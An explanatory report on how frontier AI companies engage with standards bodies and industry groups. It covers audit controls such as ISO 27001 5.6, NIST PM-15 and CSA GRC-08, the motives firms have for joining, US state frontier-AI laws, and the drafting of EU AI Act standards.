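# How frontier AI companies engage with standards bodies and industry groups

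## The practice, the requirement and the bodies involved

Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, send staff to work in organisations they do not run. Some of these are standards bodies, which write agreed technical or management documents under set rules for drafting, comment and approval. Others are industry groups, professional associations or looser expert forums. "External group" here means any of these organisations. Companies take part to hear early about new risks and coming rules, and to influence those rules. Another reason, since 2025, is that a control framework written for AI includes contact with external groups among the things an auditor can check.

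In an invented example of the practice at its best, an engineer at a company that trains language models sits on a committee drafting guidance on how to test AI agents, which are models that browse the web, run code and operate other software. At one meeting, a member from another firm describes attacks hidden in web pages that the agent reads, with nothing suspicious in the user's request. The committee adds the attack to its draft, and that week the engineer sends her colleagues a two-page note about it. The pre-release testing team finds that all its tests put the malicious instruction in the user's message, so it adds tests that hide the instruction in web pages. A month later, when the committee's guidance may still be a year from publication, the company changes its release policy to require every agent to pass these tests before release.

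For this to work, the engineer had to attend, understand what she heard and be free to repeat it. Someone at her company then had to read the note and have the authority to change a test. A company can hold seats on a dozen committees without any of this happening, and the written requirements deal mainly with whether it holds a seat.

In a governance or security framework, a control is a single requirement that an organisation can implement and an auditor can test. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, defines a control more abstractly as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. This definition is quoted from the identical text in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2024). *Why Engaging with Special Interest Groups Strengthens Your Information Security*,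 by the compliance-software vendor ISMS.online, describes a special interest group as an association of people or organisations with an interest in a particular field, who work together to solve problems and build up knowledge. In this literature, the term does not mean a lobby.

### From information security to AI

The requirement to keep in contact with outside groups predates the AI industry's interest in it. It began with computer security teams, which needed to hear about attacks on others. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and auditors certify companies against it. Control A.6.1.4 of the 2013 edition, as worded in Cloudaware's *A.6.1.4 Contact with special interest groups*, required an organisation to maintain "appropriate contacts" with special interest groups, specialist security forums and professional associations. The 2022 edition renumbered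 the control 5.6. The new text, which AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.6* reproduces, lists the same groups but drops "appropriate" and requires the organisation to "establish and maintain" contact. ISMS.online treats the new control as essentially an update of the old one.

The reasons for the control appear in a companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on each control and which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). It lists six uses of membership:

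- learning about good practice and keeping up with security news
- keeping the organisation's picture of the security environment current
- getting early warning of attacks, vulnerabilities and patches
- reaching specialist advice
- exchanging information about new technologies, products and threats
- having somebody to call during an incident

Coming legislation falls under the neighbouring control 5.5, on contact with authorities, rather than on this list. The guidance there recommends links with regulators as a way to "anticipate and prepare for upcoming changes in relevant laws or regulations". The security standards therefore separate learning about threats from learning about rules, with different contacts for each. In AI the two have largely merged, since the same committees often discuss both.

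Control 5.6 is a light obligation. BSI, the British standards organisation, explains in its *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide* for the 2013 edition that the controls in the standard's annex bind an organisation only if it deems them applicable in its Statement of Applicability, the document in which it records which controls it uses. The threshold for "contact" is also low. AuditFront's examples include professional associations such as ISACA, the sector-based centres in which companies pool threat information, and vendors' security advisory lists. On that reading, subscribing to a mailing list counts as contact, though it involves far less work than drafting a standard.

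The United States has a similar control in SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An early version, AT-5, was in the catalogue's awareness and training family. Open Security Architecture's *AT-05 Contacts With Security Groups And Associations* preserves its wording, which already named special interest groups, along with professional associations, news groups and peers in similar organisations. STIG Viewer's *AT-5 Contacts With Security Groups And Associations* records that NIST later withdrew AT-5 and folded it into PM-15, a control in the program management family. Controls in that family apply to an organisation as a whole, not to any one computer system.

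PM-15 is more specific than its ISO counterpart. In the current fifth revision of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, PM-15 calls for an organisation to "establish and institutionalize contact" with selected groups in the security and privacy communities. The organisation chooses the groups according to its mission and business. The stated purposes are to train staff, to keep up with recommended practices and technologies, and to share current information about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents. On a natural reading of "institutionalize", a contact known only to one employee, and lost when she leaves, would not be enough. NIST's minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 did not change the text of PM-15.

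US federal agencies, apart from national security ones, must by law comply with SP 800-53, as MSSP Alert reported when NIST widened the catalogue's audience to states, companies and universities. Everyone else may adopt it as a reference. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi did so, and its *PM-15 Security and Privacy Groups and Associations* applies the control to one post, the university's chief information security and privacy officer.

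### GRC-08 and the AI Controls Matrix

The AI version comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit known for its catalogue of controls for cloud computing. The CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) extended that catalogue to AI. The matrix is a free, downloadable spreadsheet. The first release, in July 2025, had 243 control objectives. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). Most of the domains carry over from cloud security, but one, Model Security, is specific to AI. Its 13 controls cover matters such as poisoned models and the protection of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

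CSA divides the AI supply chain into five roles and publishes separate guidance for each. The role that fits a frontier company is model provider, which Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes the AI models on which others build. (The remaining roles are cloud service providers, companies that run AI platforms, application builders and customers.)

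Control GRC-08, "Special Interest Groups", is in the governance, risk and compliance domain. It requires only that an organisation "establish and maintain contact with related special interest groups and other relevant entities", and do so "in line with business context". The word "related" is left over from version 4 of CSA's cloud catalogue, which has "cloud-related" in the same sentence.

GRC-08 clearly derives from the security controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party mapping of an earlier version, matches it to PM-15 and to PM-16, NIST's control on sharing threat intelligence. ISO/IEC 27001 limits the contact to security forums, and NIST limits it to security and privacy, but CSA left the subject out of GRC-08. That is an improvement for a model provider, because many of the risks it most needs to hear about, such as a model that helps with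 biological weapons, are not security flaws in the traditional sense. GRC-08 also states no purpose, whereas PM-15 includes sharing threat information and the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 includes exchanging information. A company could therefore comply with the text of GRC-08 by listening to others without contributing anything. The control also sets no minimum frequency, although the one just before it, on mapping the laws and standards that apply to the company, requires a review at least once a year.

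None of the three controls requires an organisation to act on what it learns. The Cloud Security Alliance's control comes closest, but only in the advice to auditors published alongside the matrix. Under that advice, an auditor should confirm that outside knowledge is incorporated into model development practices, infrastructure policies "or internal governance briefings". Because of the "or", an organisation could satisfy that step by presenting what it learned in a quarterly briefing, without changing a test or any other practice.

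All of this is voluntary, as CSA says organisations "can use" the matrix and has no power to impose it. A company that opts in chooses the controls that fit its role and completes a 320-question self-assessment. It can then submit this to CSA's STAR registry or seek certification from an outside auditor. GRC-08 is only a suggestion unless a company has taken that route, in which case it is an auditable requirement. A large customer could still make the matrix a condition of a contract, which would make adopting it less voluntary. The supporting material makes such a condition easier to set, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* describes the packaging of controls with assessment and audit documents as at least as consequential as the extra controls.

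CSA also has a small interest in this control. Bregkou credits version 1.1 to a CSA working group and the wider research community around it, and a company that joined that group could fairly claim to have met GRC-08. This is not unusual, since security associations have long recommended that companies join such groups. CSA has also announced a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix, covering loss of human oversight and other large-scale, irreversible harms, with a rollout from June 2026 to December 2027. The annex would bring the matrix closer to the dangers that frontier companies discuss in their own safety policies.

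### The gap in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard a company would most naturally use to certify its management of AI, does not include the same control. Its annex lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to how staff report concerns, and none of them requires contact with outside groups. The controls on third parties cover suppliers, customers and how responsibility is divided between them.

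The standard instead has general clauses, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition gives in full. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine the external issues that affect its AI management, which can include legal requirements, regulators' decisions and trends in competing products. Clause 4.2 requires it to identify "interested parties", meaning anyone who can affect its decisions or who is, or feels, affected by them, and to determine which of their requirements it will address. Under clause 7.4, it decides what to communicate externally, when, how and with whom. Senior management must consider changes in these external matters at its periodic reviews.

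A company could meet all of those clauses without joining a standards body or industry group. A law firm's newsletter and a subscription to a news service might be enough. But the clauses go further than GRC-08 in one respect, because they require management to review external changes and decide whether its own system should change too. The standard also lets an organisation add controls from other sources, so a company that already uses control 5.6 for security could extend it to AI.

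Bregkou reports that, in CSA's own comparison, only five of the 247 control objectives have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with this gap. Either GRC-08 is among the five, or CSA counts the general clauses as at least a partial match, which would be a generous reading of them.

### The bodies

"Special interest groups and other relevant entities" is a very broad phrase, and the organisations that frontier companies join differ widely in who can join and what happens to their output. The table sorts them into five types, with names and entry rules as of 2025.

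| Type | Examples | Who may join | What it produces | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards bodies | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (international); CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (European) | National standards bodies; company experts usually enter through a national committee | International and European standards on AI | Voluntary, but a European standard can acquire legal effect under the EU's AI Act |
| Professional and open technical bodies | IEEE; IETF | IEEE: individuals or organisations, depending on the project. IETF: anyone, as an individual | IEEE standards; the IETF's specifications for the internet | Voluntary; companies follow them so that products work together |
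| Consortia | MLCommons; C2PA; Coalition for Secure AI | Mainly organisations that sign up as members or sponsors, with some work open to outsiders | Benchmarks (MLCommons); a specification for recording the origin of media (C2PA); security guidance and tools (Coalition for Secure AI) | None in law; depends on adoption by members and buyers |
| Industry groups | Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models and meet the Forum's criteria | Technical reports and exchange of safety information among members | Whatever the members agree among themselves |
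| Government-convened groups | NIST's public working groups; the consortium attached to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Working groups: open to the public. Consortium: organisations that sign an agreement with NIST | Guidance, risk profiles and methods for evaluating models | Voluntary, though agencies can write the guidance into their own rules or purchasing |

Some of these names are recent. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Coalition for Secure AI dates from 2024. SC 42 belongs to a system of committees that is much older than the AI companies and whose members are countries.

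The documents with the greatest potential legal weight come from committees that a company cannot join in its own name. An employee who wants to influence SC 42 normally joins the national mirror committee, where a country's experts settle its position, and the country votes. If JTC 21 writes a standard at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the law. A consortium or an industry group is easier to enter, at least for a large developer, and usually publishes faster, but following its documents does not give a company that presumption.

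SC 42 prepared ISO/IEC 42001, and national bodies voted on the final draft between October and December 2023. The cover of that draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), carried a warning to reviewers that such documents may become standards to which national regulations refer. India adopted the text in 2024 on the recommendation of its own AI committee. By 2026 it was also a European standard, as shown by the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). European adoption is still a step short of harmonisation, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

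GRC-08 does not distinguish between these types. The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors three examples: NIST's working groups on its AI risk framework, MLCommons and IEEE's AI committees. These are sensible choices for an American company, but they include neither SC 42 nor JTC 21. A model provider that sells in Europe could join all three and still have nobody helping to write the European standards for the AI Act.

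## Why AI companies join

OpenAI takes part in at least nine standards bodies and industry groups. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42, the AI consortium that NIST leads, the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI, C2PA and the IETF. It also lists the FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for signing in to online accounts, and two newer groups at the Linux Foundation. One or two memberships would be enough for a control like GRC-08, so the controls explain little of OpenAI's participation. OpenAI says it wants to turn lessons from frontier development into practices that governments, other companies and independent assessors can use. That may well be sincere, but a company is unlikely to publish a less flattering reason. The best evidence on motives comes from an older industry.

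### What German manufacturers wanted

*Motives to standardize* (Blind and Mangelsdorf, 2016) analysed a 2008 survey of German companies that make machinery and electrical equipment. Two trade associations helped design the questionnaire, and 375 companies answered it, a 9.38% response rate. About seven in ten of them had taken part in formal standards work. The paper's ranking of motives is based on 268 of these participants, which rated twelve motives from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance).

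| Rank | Motive | Average rating | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make regulation industry-friendly | 1.18 | Regulation |
| 2 | Get the company's own content into the standard | 0.82 | Company interests |
| 3 | Prevent standards that conflict with its interests | 0.79 | Company interests |
| 4 | Solve a technical problem of the whole industry | 0.77 | Technical solution |
| 5 | Gain a head start in knowledge | 0.70 | Knowledge |
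| 6 | Prevent or anticipate regulation | 0.64 | Regulation |
| 7 | Learn from undocumented committee discussions | 0.59 | Knowledge |
| 8 | Reduce barriers to trade | 0.55 | Market access |
| 9 | Open up new markets | 0.54 | Market access |
| 10 | Make products compatible with other firms' products | 0.49 | Market access |
| 11 | Keep track of other firms' technical knowledge | 0.35 | Knowledge |
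| 12 | Solve a technical problem of its own | −0.06 | Technical solution |

The groups come from a factor analysis, a statistical method that combines motives whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. Regulation had the highest average (0.91), followed by company interests (0.81), knowledge (0.55), market access (0.53) and technical solutions (0.35). These companies cared more about influencing rules than about learning from each other, although learning mattered too.

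The first motive was rated well above the others. The ratings for the second to fifth motives differ by only 0.12 points, so their order means little. More than nine in ten companies did not reply, and those that did may have cared more about standards than the rest.

Blind and Mangelsdorf also tested which kinds of company gave each group of motives more weight. Larger companies gave less weight to knowledge as a motive, which fits the idea that small firms use committees to learn from big ones. Companies that spent more of their turnover on research gave it more weight, as did those that faced fierce competition. Frontier AI companies are very large, spend heavily on research and have aggressive rivals, so their size suggests they would care less about knowledge, while the other two traits suggest they would care more. These characteristics also explain less than a tenth of the variation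 in how companies rated knowledge, so they are a poor basis for predicting what any one company wants.

The survey's findings may not apply to AI companies for other reasons too. It covered two industries in one country and asked only about formal standards bodies, whereas AI companies do much of their standards work in consortia and industry groups. German manufacturers had also lived for years with European laws that set broad safety goals and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, while few AI companies had dealt with anything similar before 2025. The first finding, that companies join in order to influence the law where it relies on standards, is the most likely to apply to AI companies. It is unclear how a handful of AI firms would rank the other motives.

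### Learning early and shaping the result

A company on a standards committee sees a specification before outsiders do, so it has more time to adjust its products. It may also learn what other members' technology can do, because engineers unintentionally reveal this when they argue over a draft.

AI companies say they learn this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet its legal obligations, lists feedback from "industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum" among the inputs to its risk assessment, "where appropriate". This is stronger evidence than a blog post would be, because California law forbids a developer of OpenAI's size from making misleading statements about how it carries out its framework. Still, the passage gives no example of a risk OpenAI first heard about from the Forum.

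The wish to shape standards is easier to observe. In 2024 Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to outside tools and data. It later gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a standards group it had co-founded with other companies. A company that does this gives up some control, but its design becomes the starting point for everyone else, which is similar to what the German firms hoped for in their second motive. Anthropic also reports that it sits on two steering committees of the Coalition for Secure AI and works with the Cloud Security Alliance on controls for the AI industry. It is therefore helping to write the kind of requirements that auditors may later apply to it. People who know how a frontier laboratory works are useful for writing these requirements, but their involvement also creates a risk that incumbents will capture the process.

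Companies have more reason to join if legislators tie the law to the practices the industry settles on. Anthropic has proposed a US federal law under which developers would start with light requirements that "adapt as consensus best practices emerge" among industry, government and others. A company that helped form that consensus would also help decide its own future obligations.

### Promises to governments

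On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. In the second, on information sharing, they promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety (White House, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, 2023). The document gives NIST's AI risk framework as an example of such a standard. Companies could also use the forum to share information on advances in capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards.

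Five days later, four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the Forum would work on technical evaluations, benchmarks, best practices and standards, which closely matches the promise. Four large companies are unlikely to have agreed on a new organisation in five days. They had probably planned it while negotiating the commitments, and so may have promised something they had already decided to do. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not among the founders, but the wording of the promise left them free to join the Forum later or choose another body.

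Critics soon pointed out that the promise required little of companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, found "a few sound practices" in the commitments but called them "vague and voluntary". Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, objected that the commitments had no timelines or means of enforcement and let companies decide when to consult civil society on safety standards. A company could also keep its promise to join a forum while ignoring everything the forum produced.

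The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 partly closed that gap. Sixteen organisations signed, including all seven from the White House commitments and others such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories will "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards" and the science of AI risk. "Take into account" is mild, but it covers what a company does with a standard, which the 2023 promise to join a forum did not. Signatories also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, where outsiders could look for the influence of standards. However, the Seoul text did not require anyone to join a group, and a company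 could argue that publishing its research was enough of a contribution.

Companies treat membership as a way of keeping commitments they have made. Anthropic's transparency pages, for example, group the company's activities by subject and list the related commitments under each. The information sharing section includes the Frontier Model Forum and lists the Seoul commitments among the related commitments.

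### California's standards clause and its copies

The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but it is unclear from the text whether a state law would count. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on any "large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

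Such a developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, the first of which is the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the statute excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

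The clause names no standard and does not require a developer to join anything, so a company could comply by reading published documents. When he signed the bill, the Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty slightly more strongly, saying that a company must describe how it "has incorporated" such standards. Under the statute's wording, a developer could presumably comply by explaining that it had studied a standard and rejected most of it.

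Yet the clause gives companies a reason to meet. To describe "industry-consensus best practices", a developer needs a consensus to point to, and companies form one in places like the Frontier Model Forum. In late 2025 there was little consensus. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It noted that such frameworks increasingly shared a broad structure but often differed in terminology, processes and implementation.

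OpenAI answers the clause in two sentences near the start of its framework. It describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI risk framework, and by frontier safety laws. It says it also draws on industry best practices and on a proposal for responsible scaling policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The passage does not link any part of ISO 42001 to a practice at OpenAI, so readers cannot tell what the company would do differently without the standard. The security chapter is more specific, probably because security standards are older and auditors know how to test compliance with them. It names ISO 27001 and three related standards with which the company aligns its security and privacy programme.

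New York has almost the same clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the framework requirements in the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as copied from California's. One difference that could matter is that the RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating standards, and two sentences might not be enough. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

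Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar standards clause, which applies from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state also requires an annual outside audit. The Springfield Business Journal reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to audits "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". The objection has some merit, since an auditor with no agreed standard must rely on personal judgement. The audit requirement also gives developers a strong reason to get standards written before 2028, preferably with help from their own engineers.

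California may go further. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies have more at stake in a standard's wording when they must meet the standard than when they must only describe how they use it.

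### Reassuring customers and regulators

A standard lets a company prove claims about its products to customers it has not worked with before. Suppose a bank buys an application from one firm, built on a second firm's model and running in a third firm's data centre. Without common criteria, the bank has to question all three separately and compare answers that use different terms. OpenAI gives this problem as a reason for helping to found the Appia Foundation, one of its two Linux Foundation groups. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria, which OpenAI expects will produce clearer evidence that different organisations can reuse.

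Anthropic is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and presents its certifications as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That description is generous. An auditor found that the company's management system meets the standard, which does not establish that a particular model is safe.

A company that wants to reassure buyers and regulators can be certified to an existing standard without helping to write it, so reassurance is a reason to join mainly where no suitable standard exists yet. For example, buyers and regulators have no settled way to compare tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer that wants credit for its testing has to help create one.

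### Heading off stricter law

"Prevent or anticipate regulation" came sixth in the German survey. The phrase covers both stopping regulation and preparing for it, so the answers do not show how many companies hoped to stop it.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI came close to stating this motive openly in a letter to California. OpenAI (2025) warned the state against driving innovation away and argued that CAISI and the EU's code of practice had testing capacity that no state could match. It said states "genuinely interested in safety" should encourage developers to work with those agencies. The argument has some merit, since certain tests require classified knowledge. But it also shows how a company can use its cooperation with one outside body as a reason for lawmakers elsewhere to do less.

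California passed the law anyway, in a softened form. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Andrews reported that New York's governor signed a weaker text than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". The companies' voluntary work did not prevent legislation, but it seems to have supplied much of the content. It is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to ordinary lobbying.

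The industry split over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet and two other associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. A company that already spends money on a practice has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to want its rivals required to do the same.

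OpenAI's later position also counts against a simple explanation of why companies join. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had supported the California, New York and Illinois laws and wanted mandatory national rules. He endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He also wrote that the company would build industry standards "with or without government support" to complement federal safeguards. A company gives up little by supporting a law that mostly describes what it already does, so the real test will be whether OpenAI supports a standard that would delay one of its models.

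### The case for staying out

Taking part requires staff time, which is hardest for small companies to spare. A start-up with three safety specialists gives up a good part of its expertise when it sends one of them to drafting meetings. A company with thousands of engineers can spare people more easily, although few people anywhere understand both frontier models and committee procedure. Wakke, Blind and de Vries found that among service companies in the Netherlands, larger firms were more likely to take part in formal standards work, as were exporters and firms that innovated or did their own research. Frontier developers fit that description well.

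Large research-heavy companies worry more about revealing secrets. An engineer who explains in a meeting why a test for biological misuse is too easy may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Blind and Mangelsdorf report from earlier studies that companies become more likely to join as their research spending rises, but only up to a threshold. The manufacturers in their own survey spent an average of about 4% of turnover on research. Frontier AI companies spend far more, so they may be well past the threshold. They still join, perhaps because members can attend meetings without discussing anything sensitive.

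Joining may also limit how a company can use its patents. Many standards bodies require participants to declare patents that a standard would depend on, and to license them free or on reasonable terms. This matters most to older technology companies with large patent portfolios. It matters less to a laboratory that protects its methods mainly by keeping them secret, for which the greater risk is that an employee reveals them.

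Any company can use a published standard without helping to write it, and this is the cheapest option. NIST's guidance is free to download, and a copy of an ISO standard costs far less than an engineer's time. A company that stays out misses the early warning, the informal discussion and the chance to object, but many companies can manage without these. Firms that build applications on other companies' models and small developers below California's thresholds can usually wait for the final text.

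Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it is harder for any one of them to free-ride on the others' standards work. If a company stays away, its rivals may write the practices that regulators then treat as the industry consensus. But a small group of companies also needs formal committees less, since its members can settle matters among themselves. *Driving forces for standardization at standardization development organizations*, a study of 19 sectors in Germany, found that formal standards work increased with industry concentration up to a threshold, and then declined. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, its largest companies will put more effort into groups they control, such as the Frontier Model Forum, than into committees where a national delegation can outvote them.

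## How taking part gives early knowledge of rules

Formal standards take years to write, and for most of that time only the committee and the national bodies behind it can read the text. Wakke, Blind and Ramel (2016), in *The impact of participation within formal standardization on firm performance*, describe a draft standard as a temporary "club good" that only members can use until it is published.

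### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national standards body such as BSI or its German counterpart, DIN. The countries on the relevant committee vote on whether to start work, and in ISO several of them must also promise to supply experts. Those experts form a working group and write the working draft, often in several versions. They decide most of the content at this stage. In ISO the whole committee then reviews a committee draft, a step that CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies behind JTC 21, can skip.

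The text becomes public at the enquiry stage, normally for twelve weeks, when national bodies invite comments from anyone in their country. The working group then revises the text, again in private, and the national bodies vote on the result. In ISO, a final draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. CEN and CENELEC also take each country's population into account.

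| Stage | Who can read the text | Who can comment | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies and their experts; some national bodies also post proposals online | The same people | National bodies on the committee |
| Working draft | The working group and its parent committee | Mainly the working group's experts | Usually nobody; the group works by consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies on the committee and their mirror committees | The same people, through their national body | National bodies, if consensus is in doubt |
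| Public enquiry | Anyone, sometimes for a fee | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies |
| Final vote | National bodies and their mirror committees; some final drafts are also on sale | National bodies, mostly on editorial errors | National bodies |
| Publication | Anyone who buys a copy | Anyone, at the next revision | Nobody |

Outsiders therefore get one good look at the text before it is final, after the committee has made the main decisions. According to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British project that follows AI standards, until the first of the AI Act standards reached enquiry, people needed "insider access to committee meetings" to get a clear picture of the work, or had to piece together minutes and draft work programmes. The contributor has since built a free online tool that tracks the drafts.

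### A seat without a vote

The members of ISO, CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, so a company has no vote of its own. The cover of a 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists members from 34 countries, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. In each country's mirror committee, companies, researchers, public authorities and other interested groups debate a draft until they agree on the country's position.

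DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German group on foundational standards and conformity as responsible for JTC 21's standard on quality management. An American AI developer with an office in Berlin could apply for a seat in this group and argue for a change to the draft. If the other members disagreed, DIN could vote for the draft unchanged, and the developer would have no vote of its own. But the employee it sent would still have read the drafts that the group received and heard why other members objected to her proposal. DIN could also nominate her to the European working group, where she would help write the text.

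For early knowledge, then, the seat matters more than the vote. A company can lose every argument in a mirror committee and still know what is coming. (ETSI, the third European standards body, does admit companies as members, but the Commission gave the AI Act work to CEN and CENELEC.)

### Why a draft foretells a rule

The AI Act states many duties in general terms. Article 17, for example, applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. It requires providers of these systems to run a quality management system and lists the subjects this must cover, but doesn't specify which procedures or records would be enough. JTC 21's standards are supposed to fill in that detail.

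Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the law, but only for the requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the provider but has to overcome that presumption. A provider can instead choose its own method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. This is slower and riskier, so most companies will presumably follow the standard.

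This makes a draft a good forecast of what regulators will accept. Annex ZA of the quality-management draft relates the standard to the requirements of the AI Act. A compliance team with an early copy can use the annex to see which duties the standard is meant to cover, and compare the standard's clauses with what the company already does.

The forecast can still prove wrong after a standard is published. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and submits it for citation in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. The presumption of conformity depends on that citation.

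JTC 21's programme is well behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects and wanted them by April 2025. Its Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that work was slower than expected, partly because committees struggled to agree on what each standard should cover. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, the measures included fewer stages before publication and a smaller drafting group to finish the most delayed texts. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. The smaller group could also concentrate early knowledge of the standards, since fewer people would be present while it settled the wording.

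The first AI Act standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not reach public enquiry until May. The same programme includes standards on other subjects, including cybersecurity and logging.

The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models did not get the same delay. Their duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

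### The quality-management standard, step by step

The quality-management standard, called prEN 18286 in draft and EN 18286 since publication, is the only AI Act standard to have gone from request to publication. It is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, but it also matters to a frontier company, which may sell such a system itself. Customers who build one on the company's model may also ask it for documents, because the draft has a section on the supply chain.

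| Date | Event | Who could read the latest text |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the AI Act standards | No text yet |
| 10 September 2025 | Due date for sending the draft to enquiry | The committee |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens, seven weeks late | Anyone |
| 22 January 2026 | European enquiry closes | The committee, as it revises the text |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes | National bodies and their committees |
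| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | National bodies and their committees |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC announces publication | Anyone who buys a copy |

CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the due date and the opening date. The closing date is less certain. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* gives 27 December 2025, while a blog post by the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025), which also covers later events, gives 22 January 2026. The January date is exactly twelve weeks after the opening, the normal length of an enquiry. The December date may have been a deadline for sending comments to a national body, which would need time to prepare its own response.

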